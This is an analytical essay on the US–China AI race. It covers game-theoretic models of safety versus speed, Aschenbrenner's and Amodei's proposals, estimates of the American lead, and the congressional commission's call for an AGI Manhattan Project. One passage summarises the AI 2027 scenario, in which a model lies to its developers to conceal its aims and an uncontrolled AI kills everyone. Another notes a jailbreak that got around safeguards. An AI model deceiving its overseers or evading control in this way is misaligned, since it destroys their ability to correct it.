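Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *d*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be just under *s* − *d*. If it doesn't try, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower will cut corners only if

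*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. This agrees with the result in the paper, which caps the figure at 1 because nothing can be safer than complete safety.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
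| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, a leader that tried for a safety level of 0.5 could be beaten by a follower that dropped to just under 0.4. The follower would take that gamble because losing would be worth nothing to it, so the leader has to drop to 0.1 to prevent this. With an enmity of 0.2, losing to a leader at 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, to the follower. It would gain nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stay at 0.5. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.2 therefore raises the leader's safety level as much as making the lead five times longer.

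In the model, a longer lead makes the leader safer, which is Aschenbrenner's main point. But enmity matters just as much, so if the United States doubled its lead while enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, it would be no safer than before. The campaign for a lead is likely to increase enmity, because a government that wants trillions of dollars for a national project has to persuade people that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the free world's survival is at stake.

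In this derivation, the follower's enmity limits the leader, and here that enmity depends on how Beijing would feel about an American victory. Chinese officials who read that American superintelligence could destroy their nuclear forces have good reason to think an American victory would be a disaster for them. Calling China an existential threat can therefore use up the margin that a lead provides, because China learns from it what to expect if it loses.

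Aschenbrenner has a partial answer, though he doesn't put it in these terms. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China the bargain he proposes for other non-democratic countries, a share of the benefits in return for restraint, and promise to stay out of its affairs. If Beijing believed this promise, its enmity would fall. In the model, the promise would do the most good early, while the follower is still deciding how much safety to sacrifice. Aschenbrenner prefers to wait because he thinks China will negotiate only when it knows it cannot win. By then, though, China would have little reason to trust a promise from a country about to become strong enough to break it.

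The lead in the model is the leader's head start divided by the time complete safety would take, so a lead of 1 is just long enough to achieve it. If complete safety took exactly the six months that Aschenbrenner mentions, a two-month lead would be about 0.33. With maximum enmity, this would give the leader a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster. Nobody knows how long complete safety would really take, so this conversion is only an illustration.

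Armstrong and colleagues also found that reducing the number of teams usually makes the race safer, which supports merging the American labs. The leading lab's nearest rival may now be another American lab only weeks behind, while a merged project's nearest rival would be a Chinese lab some months behind.

They were more surprised that disaster becomes more likely when teams learn how their capabilities compare. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one in two if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to two in three if everybody knows every team's capability, because a trailing team that knows the race is close has the most reason to take risks. But uninformed teams in the model judge the odds correctly, while real governments that lack information about a rival have often assumed the worst.

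### Whether a government would spend its lead

In the model, the leader always uses its whole lead to improve safety, because it wants its AI to work and has no reason to be further ahead than it needs to be. The argument for a national project depends on a real government doing the same, and governments' past behavior gives little reason to expect that.

Scientists at Los Alamos kept working after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale program, so for most of its life the Manhattan Project had no serious German competitor. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. Oppenheimer later testified that people at Los Alamos never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan was still a reason to continue, but the project had started out of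 fear of a German bomb.

In the late 1950s American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Some intelligence estimates predicted that it would have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and even that was too high. The Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

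In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a halt to nuclear testing would favor the United States, because it was ahead in warhead design. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Aschenbrenner could cite this history in his favor, because being ahead made it easier for the United States to accept a pause, and the pause ended when its rival resumed testing. But it also counts against him, because the three countries paused for almost three years during the Cold War, far longer than the six months he has in mind.

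Gideon Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, sees a political obstacle to slowing down once a project has a lead. A government can launch a national AGI project only by convincing Congress, the military and the public that national survival depends on winning. To use that lead, it would then have to persuade the same people to accept several months of deliberate delay, just when winning seemed closest. Security officials who had spent years in a race might also keep seeing one after the rival had fallen far behind, as Cold War officials did over the missile gap.

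It isn't certain that China is racing now. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, government services and the military. But that September, Volz and Metz (2026) wrote in The New York Times, in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, that both countries see the race as decisive for military and economic power. Both accounts can be true if China is competing hard in AI without making superintelligence its goal. Aschenbrenner expects that to change once the Chinese leadership sees what the technology can do. An American crash program would be one of the clearest ways to show them.

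*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes in detail what the choice might look like. Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that a later model has been lying to them about interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, apparently because the results could expose its real aims. The company has to decide whether to carry on or go back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, China is only a few months behind, and the executives and defense officials making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

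The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the government deploys the company's AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to a safer kind of model, and the government pools the computing power of the American labs and brings in outside researchers. They build a superintelligence that people can control, though it answers to a small committee of officials and executives.

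Both endings start from the same lead, so its length doesn't explain why they differ. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first, following their best guesses, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They also say that *AI 2027* is a prediction, not a recommendation. The story shows that forecasters who had thought hard about the decision found it plausible that nobody would use a lead of a few months, though it can't prove how officials would behave. The slowdown ending also gives Aschenbrenner some support, because pooling the computing power helps make up for the time OpenBrain loses.

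Aschenbrenner's best answer to these objections is that a country with a lead can "cash in" part of it if safety requires. A government might waste a two-year lead, but it could not slow down with a lead of only two months.

This is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for racing to get it. Whether the race is worthwhile depends on how likely the government is to use the lead for safety, and on how much danger the race adds. Aschenbrenner says very little about how likely the government is to use the lead this way. He proposes no rule that would commit The Project to a pause, such as one triggered automatically by certain test results. Without such a rule, the people in charge would face the same choice as OpenBrain's executives.

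Another problem, raised by Katzke and Futerman, is that a rival may not tolerate a lead long enough to be used for safety work. If China believed it was going to lose and that losing would put it at America's mercy, it might attack American data centers before the project was finished. It would be more likely to hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of sabotage and first strikes, and he proposes offering China a deal partly to avoid them. The offer would have to come late enough for China to accept that it has lost, but early enough to keep it from attacking.

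### How long the American lead is

Volz and Metz report that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead of China. That is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two-month lead than to his two-year lead. A single six-month delay would use up all of it.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single index, found a similar gap over a longer period. In its data from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

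Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary mainly because they rely on different tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published results suggesting its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own evaluation and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers could not have prepared for them, and CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. The longer estimate is therefore more credible, though it comes from an agency of one of the two competitors.

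The gap seems to have narrowed by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to an American model from the previous December. In hacking and related skills, it matched an American model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best Chinese models with downloadable weights lagged by four to five months on its own cyber tasks. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months for such models.

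In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), which pointed to its top scores in front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the latest American ones at cyber tasks, including writing code to exploit software flaws. Cyber ability bears more directly on military power than front-end coding does, so the government tests are the better guide to the kind of lead Aschenbrenner cares about.

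When the leading models all score close together on a test, a small difference in scores can also mean a lead of several months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That lead may still take months to make up.

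All these comparisons use released models, and companies may withhold their best systems for some time. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap between release dates of comparable models at under two months. Another replied that Anthropic had already been using a much stronger model internally in February, which would make the true gap about six months. Internal models matter a great deal for Aschenbrenner's argument because an intelligence explosion would start with the models that labs use for their own research.

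By late November, estimates of the American lead were rising again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of American chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models. The best estimate for 2026 is therefore a lead of about six months, and most careful estimates fall between four and nine months.

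The American advantage in computing power is larger. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable American advantage. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of which it labels speculative, training GPT-5 took roughly four times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese models of 2025, and about sixteen times as much as training DeepSeek's R1. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. These figures compare individual models from 2025, not the two countries' total computing power.

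In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. He thought China could make enough adequate chips, since Huawei's were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. China had also added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Its advantage in power may yet prove important, but in 2026 chips were still holding China back.

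An advantage in computing power might be easier to use for safety than an advantage in time. If the United States had four times as much computing power as China for AI research, it could give half to alignment and still have twice China's total for making its systems more capable. It would not need to pause and give a rival the chance to catch up. The advantage would also matter more once AI systems did most of the research, because the number of automated researchers a country could run would depend on its chips.

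Imitation helps explain how Chinese labs stay within months of the leaders despite having fewer chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of the benefit of the original training at a fraction of the cost. American officials have accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property, and the Trump administration responded to their progress with new threats in July, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Distillation may also account for Kimi K3's uneven performance, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. A model trained on another's answers could do well on common tasks and poorly on those the answers rarely covered.

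Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and argues that the size of the lead depends on stopping distillation and keeping advanced chips away from Chinese labs. Without both measures, it expects China to be close to the frontier by then. A lab can also prevent distillation by not releasing a model. American companies would have a strong reason to withhold their models during an intelligence explosion, when their best systems would be worth more as researchers than as products. The lead might then grow quickly.

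Keeping a model private does not protect it from theft. A spy who copied the weights would wipe out the lead, whether it was six months or two years. Aschenbrenner also worried about the theft of ideas. He thought American algorithms might soon give as much of an advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call.

Better security would protect the lead, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it also has drawbacks. Isolating data centers from outside networks and closely monitoring researchers is expensive and may drive away the best people. Tighter security would also concentrate the work in fewer places, which would be easier to attack. These measures would slow the project, which would shorten its lead.

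## Amodei's coalition of democracies, a lead held by private companies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that democracies pursue a lead in AI while companies like his own build and hold the models. His proposal relies on a lead as heavily as Aschenbrenner's essay, published four months earlier.

Amodei spends most of the essay on how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace in the same way, since it would also be very good at propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

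### The entente strategy

Amodei's current guess at the right plan is an "entente strategy," named after the title of a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

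Aschenbrenner and Amodei both cite Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing the benefits, but they would ask different things of Beijing. Aschenbrenner would promise to stay out of China's affairs if it gave up its superintelligence project. Amodei wants coalition members to help promote democracy, and hopes that AI will help dissidents everywhere else. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that Amodei's bargain would end Communist Party rule about as surely as defeat would. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that means high enmity, which reduces the safety that a given lead provides.

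In this plan, governments control exports, buy AI for their armies and intelligence services, and make the offers to other countries, while companies train and own the models. Amodei says the strategy needs close cooperation between governments and companies, but he doesn't say who decides when they disagree.

The magazine Current Affairs criticized Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He partly accepts the point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay in which he warns that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens. He would ban them from using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He also suggests that bodies outside the executive branch may have to oversee autonomous weapons, because a handful of people could otherwise command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

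Anthropic has tried to impose limits of this kind as a supplier. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, as The Decoder noted, but refused to let anyone use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai link these two limits to the contract dispute of early 2026, in which the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply.

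### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, answered Amodei the same month. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls the entente a delusion and objects above all to "scaling quickly," which he takes to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

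He considers it very likely that AGI will come first. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which doesn't show that the models lack harmful aims. He thought research on controlling systems that combine language models with memory and other software was still primitive.

Tegmark would let companies build any "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, as long as it meets national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do when they show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He doesn't think this has to begin with a treaty, because neither the Communist Party nor the American government wants to lose power to a machine, and each therefore has its own reasons to ban uncontrollable AGI at home.

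Several readers doubted that self-interest would be enough. Leaders who expect to keep control of AGI might set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building it for the military. One reader added that racing could make sense even if control would probably fail, depending on how likely China was to build AGI anyway and how bad that would be.

A rough calculation shows how much these judgments matter. Give a controlled American AGI a value of 1, a loss of control 0, a controlled Chinese AGI *v*, and a world in which neither country builds AGI 0.8. Suppose the United States always wins if it races, but loses control with probability *r*. If it holds back, China goes ahead anyway with probability *q* and has an even chance of keeping control. Racing is then the better choice only if

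1 − *r* > 0.5*qv* + 0.8(1 − *q*).

| Risk of losing control in a race (*r*) | Value of a controlled Chinese AGI (*v*) | Racing is better only if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 91% |
| 70% | 0.1 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.5 | never |
| 90% | 0.1 | 93% |

The inputs are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who considers a Chinese victory nearly as bad as a loss of control can favor racing at a 70% risk, even if they are only two-thirds sure that China would go ahead regardless. Tegmark thinks the risk is very high and that China has good reason to hold back, so for him racing is almost never worth it.

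Amodei did not answer Tegmark by name, but he gave a better defense of the lead in January 2026 than he had in 2024. He denies that control is bound to fail. He argues that pessimists treat a loose argument about incentives as proof, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and don't pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. He also considers a halt impossible, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped.

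More importantly, he changed his account of how a lead would be useful. Denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. This answers much of Tegmark's complaint, because slowing a rival creates a lead without requiring anyone to go faster. The buffer might be enough if alignment needs an extra year or two of work, but it would be little help if alignment took the couple of decades that Tegmark was prepared to wait.

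Amodei still wants democracies to move fast enough to win comfortably, and he admits that this conflicts with taking care. He doesn't say how much of the buffer he would use. He also writes that misalignment has a "measurable probability" but offers no measurement, though Tegmark had asked for one.

### A target of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, a policy paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic set a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead over China by 2028. That would be two to four times the current lead, and China would not match the major American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

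Most of the plan concerns chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027, so Chinese labs badly need American hardware. Smugglers supply some of it. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centers, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector under stricter controls.

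Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fake accounts is illegal, and to help labs share evidence of it. It wants democracies to adopt AI faster and export more of it, because China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use sooner.

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because a large lead would give Washington more leverage. It would also ease the pressure on labs to skip tests and on governments to avoid regulation. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that, when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

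In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputed the case for a large lead. He isn't convinced that it would make anyone safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race, and their model favors a longer lead if enmity stays the same. His stronger objection is that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation, especially if governments later want to verify agreements with devices built into the chips. China is less likely to accept such devices from a country that has spent years refusing to sell it chips.

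The Chinese reaction suggests he is right about the damage. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper a lobbying document meant to weaken competitors and noted that Anthropic charges dozens of times as much as DeepSeek. A state newspaper has its own reasons to write this, and Anthropic could be right about the policy even if it profits from it. But talks will be harder to start if Beijing sees them as part of a plan to contain China.

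The nuclear precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union joined the 1958 pause in testing while it was behind in warhead design, which supports Anthropic's position. But it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

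### Whether there is a finish line

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest over whose values and rules shape AI. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a RAND paper, also rejects a sprint to AGI and proposes planning for a marathon whose outcome depends on how widely each country uses AI. Ding takes the same view, and points out that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

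But Anthropic still describes something like a sprint. It warns that the chance to lock in a lead may soon pass, and expects an advantage in computing power to compound as AI helps build its successors. Amodei had written in January that the leader might pull away permanently once AI could design the next generation, and that no authoritarian country should get there first. If Ding is right about the pace, a lead of a year or two matters much less, and the damage from chip controls matters more. One of Ding's readers replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself.

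Treating the race as having no end also makes it harder to say when to use the lead, because there will always be a reason to save it for later. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says to slow down in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

### What remains of Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead applies almost unchanged without a government project, because a safety margin is useful whoever owns the labs. His argument for protection against spies also applies, though intelligence agencies would have to guard several companies instead of one site.

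Competition among American labs is the hardest problem for Amodei. A company that slowed down alone would lose its place to another American company, however far ahead of China both were. Aschenbrenner would solve this by merging the labs. Amodei relies on industry standards and regulation, though he complained in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals. Modest rules would use up little of the lead, while a pause of several months would use up far more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, and that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power.

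On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the leading labs to slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper added that the same companies were still expanding their computing power and preparing new models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reported that Amodei had also asked for measures to slow China and widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

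Critics attacked the September proposal from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it would help Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked why Amodei assumed America would control an AI powerful enough to give it such dominance, when he warned in the same essay that AI might escape human control. Amodei was willing to give up some of the lead, but in December he said he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

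Aschenbrenner's fear that a chief executive could use superintelligence to seize power applies to Amodei's plan. Amodei lists AI companies among those that might do this, though he worries more about governments. To restrain them, he proposes outside scrutiny and public promises, which are weaker than the courts and military traditions Aschenbrenner relies on. But independent companies can refuse to help a president abuse AI, and merging them under military direction would remove that check.

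Aschenbrenner is also right that only governments can fight wars or sign treaties. This leaves a gap in Amodei's entente, because private companies would own the benefits he wants to offer other countries. The US government could not promise those benefits to anyone until it had bought them or ordered the companies to provide them.

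## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that advises Congress, proposed that the government pay for AGI. Most of its members in 2024 were former officials or congressional aides with experience in trade, defense or foreign policy, and the commission has no connection to AI safety research. Most of its report that year dealt with matters such as trade, Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods.

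Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it debated China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. The party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the twelve members. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each led jointly by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations that Congress is free to ignore.

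The commission's report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations. The commissioners listed the ten they considered most important, with the AGI program first. All twelve voted for the report, though a vote on nearly 800 pages doesn't show how strongly each of them supported the AGI program.

### What the commission asked for

The commission called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and named two specific steps.

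The first was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, so an agency can rarely promise a supplier much more than a year of funding. A company could more easily borrow money to build a large data center if the government had agreed to use it for several years.

The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings under Title I of the Defense Production Act. A supplier must fill orders with the lower rating, DO, before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before all others. In 2007, the Pentagon gave the DX rating to mine-resistant trucks so that troops in Iraq would get them sooner. With the same rating, the AGI program could buy chips or electrical transformers ahead of commercial customers and most weapons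 programs.

A priority rating works by moving a few orders ahead of many others. The commission would have applied it to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which might include almost anything in a data center. But most customers waiting for advanced chips in 2024 were already AI companies. If all their orders had the top rating, none would move up the queue. If only some did, the government would be choosing which companies got to build AGI, and the commission didn't explain how it should choose.

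These steps are much milder than Aschenbrenner's forecast. The recommendation would not merge the labs, move their researchers to a guarded site or put them under a chain of command. OpenAI and Google could both take government money and keep competing. On Cheng and Katzke's list of government controls, the program would fall under contracts, well short of ownership.

The commission also left out most of what Congress would need to know before setting up such a program. It gave no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out. It did not name an agency to run the program, set a deadline or say whether there should be one project or several. The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would end up with AGI, but the recommendation doesn't specify who would own the model or decide how to use it, and it doesn't mention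 protecting the weights from theft.

The recommendation's largest omission is the possibility that people could lose control of a machine that, by the commission's definition, would surpass the best human minds at every task. The key findings of the technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, also omit this risk. They compare the two countries' chips, cloud computing, models and data. The danger described at the start of that chapter is that Chinese progress could weaken American military and economic leadership and tip the balance of power.

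The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full report on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always where the commission recommends a race to build it. The report therefore doesn't discuss how to control AGI. USCC's *Recommendations*, on the commission's website, comes closest to raising the issue by defining AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but this may be an accident, since the printed report says "surpass".

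This omission separates the commission from Aschenbrenner more than any difference over contracts or mergers. He wanted a long lead partly so that the United States could slow down when its systems became dangerous without falling behind. The commission also wanted a lead but gave no sign of wanting to use it for that purpose.

### The evidence that China was racing

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Readers might have expected the commission to document such a race, since it is the whole reason for the program.

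The technology chapter shows that China wants to lead the world in AI and is spending heavily on it, including for military uses. It describes several government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. It also covers earlier state programs, including Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, and the 863 Program of 1986, which funded research in selected technologies. This history is good evidence that China could organize a crash program for AGI, but not that it had started one. The commission also found that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in models, advanced chips and total computing power.

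Lovely searched the report for proof of Helberg's claim and found none. He said that 793 pages should have included solid evidence that China was racing, though he did not claim that it wasn't. Helberg did not reply to his questions.

Lovely also examined the Chinese plan that American officials quote most often, a 2017 government document that aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It called for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by then, or about $190 billion by Lovely's estimate. A market forecast he cites expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by that date anyway, and the American one $224 billion. The plan shows that the government wanted a large new industry, but it is weak evidence about Chinese intentions in 2024 because it predates ChatGPT by five years.

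He also found technical mistakes in the report. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that few people with a technical background checked the AI material, though the report could still be right about Chinese policy.

The commissioners may have had evidence they couldn't publish. They received classified briefings, and the report can have a classified annex. But the briefing topics listed in their letter to Congress include Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese surveillance from the air and space, but not AGI. Their official trips abroad that year were to Taiwan and Japan. A commission delegation next visited mainland China in July 2026, the first such visit in seven years.

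The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, replying to Lovely, cited the physicist Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a longtime China hawk. Hsu had talked to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, and reported that nobody was interested in an AI arms race. He said Chinese science discourages daring leaps but is excellent at following up once the goal is clear and the government has given the order. The people he met were confident that if Americans built something important, China could copy it within a few years and sell it for less. Few of them would risk a billion dollars on a single training run without approval from the very top.

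Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it got AGI a year before China and Chinese leaders responded with a crash program of their own. Washington could spend that year sabotaging Chinese data centers, asking the United Nations to ban rival projects, selling China access or enjoying the economic growth. Gwern doubted that anyone had chosen among these options, and thought that asking the AGI for a plan was not a serious answer. The commission's recommendation does not cover what to do after acquiring AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner had at least planned to offer China a deal.

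Hsu's account is out of date in one respect, because it predates January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model showed how close a Chinese lab could get to the American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named AGI as his company's goal in 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did the same in 2025. Helberg had a point if "China" means Chinese companies, but their pursuit of AGI doesn't prove that China has a state project, any more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's proves that the United States has one.

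Newer evidence mostly suggests that the Chinese state wants to use AI widely and depend less on foreigners. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Beijing wants a general-purpose technology and is not aiming for AGI, which is consistent with several other accounts. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes an April 2025 Politburo session at which Xi Jinping urged a nationwide effort to make the country self-reliant in AI hardware and software. The institute interprets this largely as a response to American restrictions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because of what Beijing wants.

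The commission's own staff provided some of the best evidence of this kind. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. Most Chinese labs publish their model weights, and other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Publishing weights helps win customers and set standards, but it would be a strange way to pursue a decisive military advantage, since any rival can download them.

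That openness may not last. In November 2026 a commission bulletin, listed on USCC's *All Announcements* page, reported that China had proposed restricting exports of frontier AI models. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Aschenbrenner had predicted that Chinese leaders would change course once they understood what superintelligence could do. These are signs that some of them now take it seriously, but they don't show how the leadership will respond. A government that fears losing control of AI might want an agreement, or it might want to make sure that nobody else reaches superintelligence first.

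So Helberg's claim was poorly supported when he made it, and two years later there is still no good public evidence of a Chinese state program to build AGI. China could have a secret program, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, but it would need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies have struggled to get even for the models they sell openly.

### From Aschenbrenner's essay to Washington

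The commission's proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's so closely that readers may assume he inspired it. Both compare AGI to the atomic bomb, call for huge government funding, and present China as the competitor.

The dates suggest that the essay could have influenced the commission's report. The commission held its hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024, four months before the essay came out, so the witnesses could not have been responding to it. But the commissioners kept updating the report until 11 October. By then the essay's readers included Ivanka Trump, the daughter of the soon-to-be president, who had recommended it to her followers on X in September.

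This documents the essay's influence on the conversation in Washington, but not on the commission. No commissioner seems to have credited the essay in public. The commission's Manhattan Project comparison is weak evidence that it drew on the essay, because Samuel Hammond had used the same comparison for a national AI project in May 2023, and people had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years before that.

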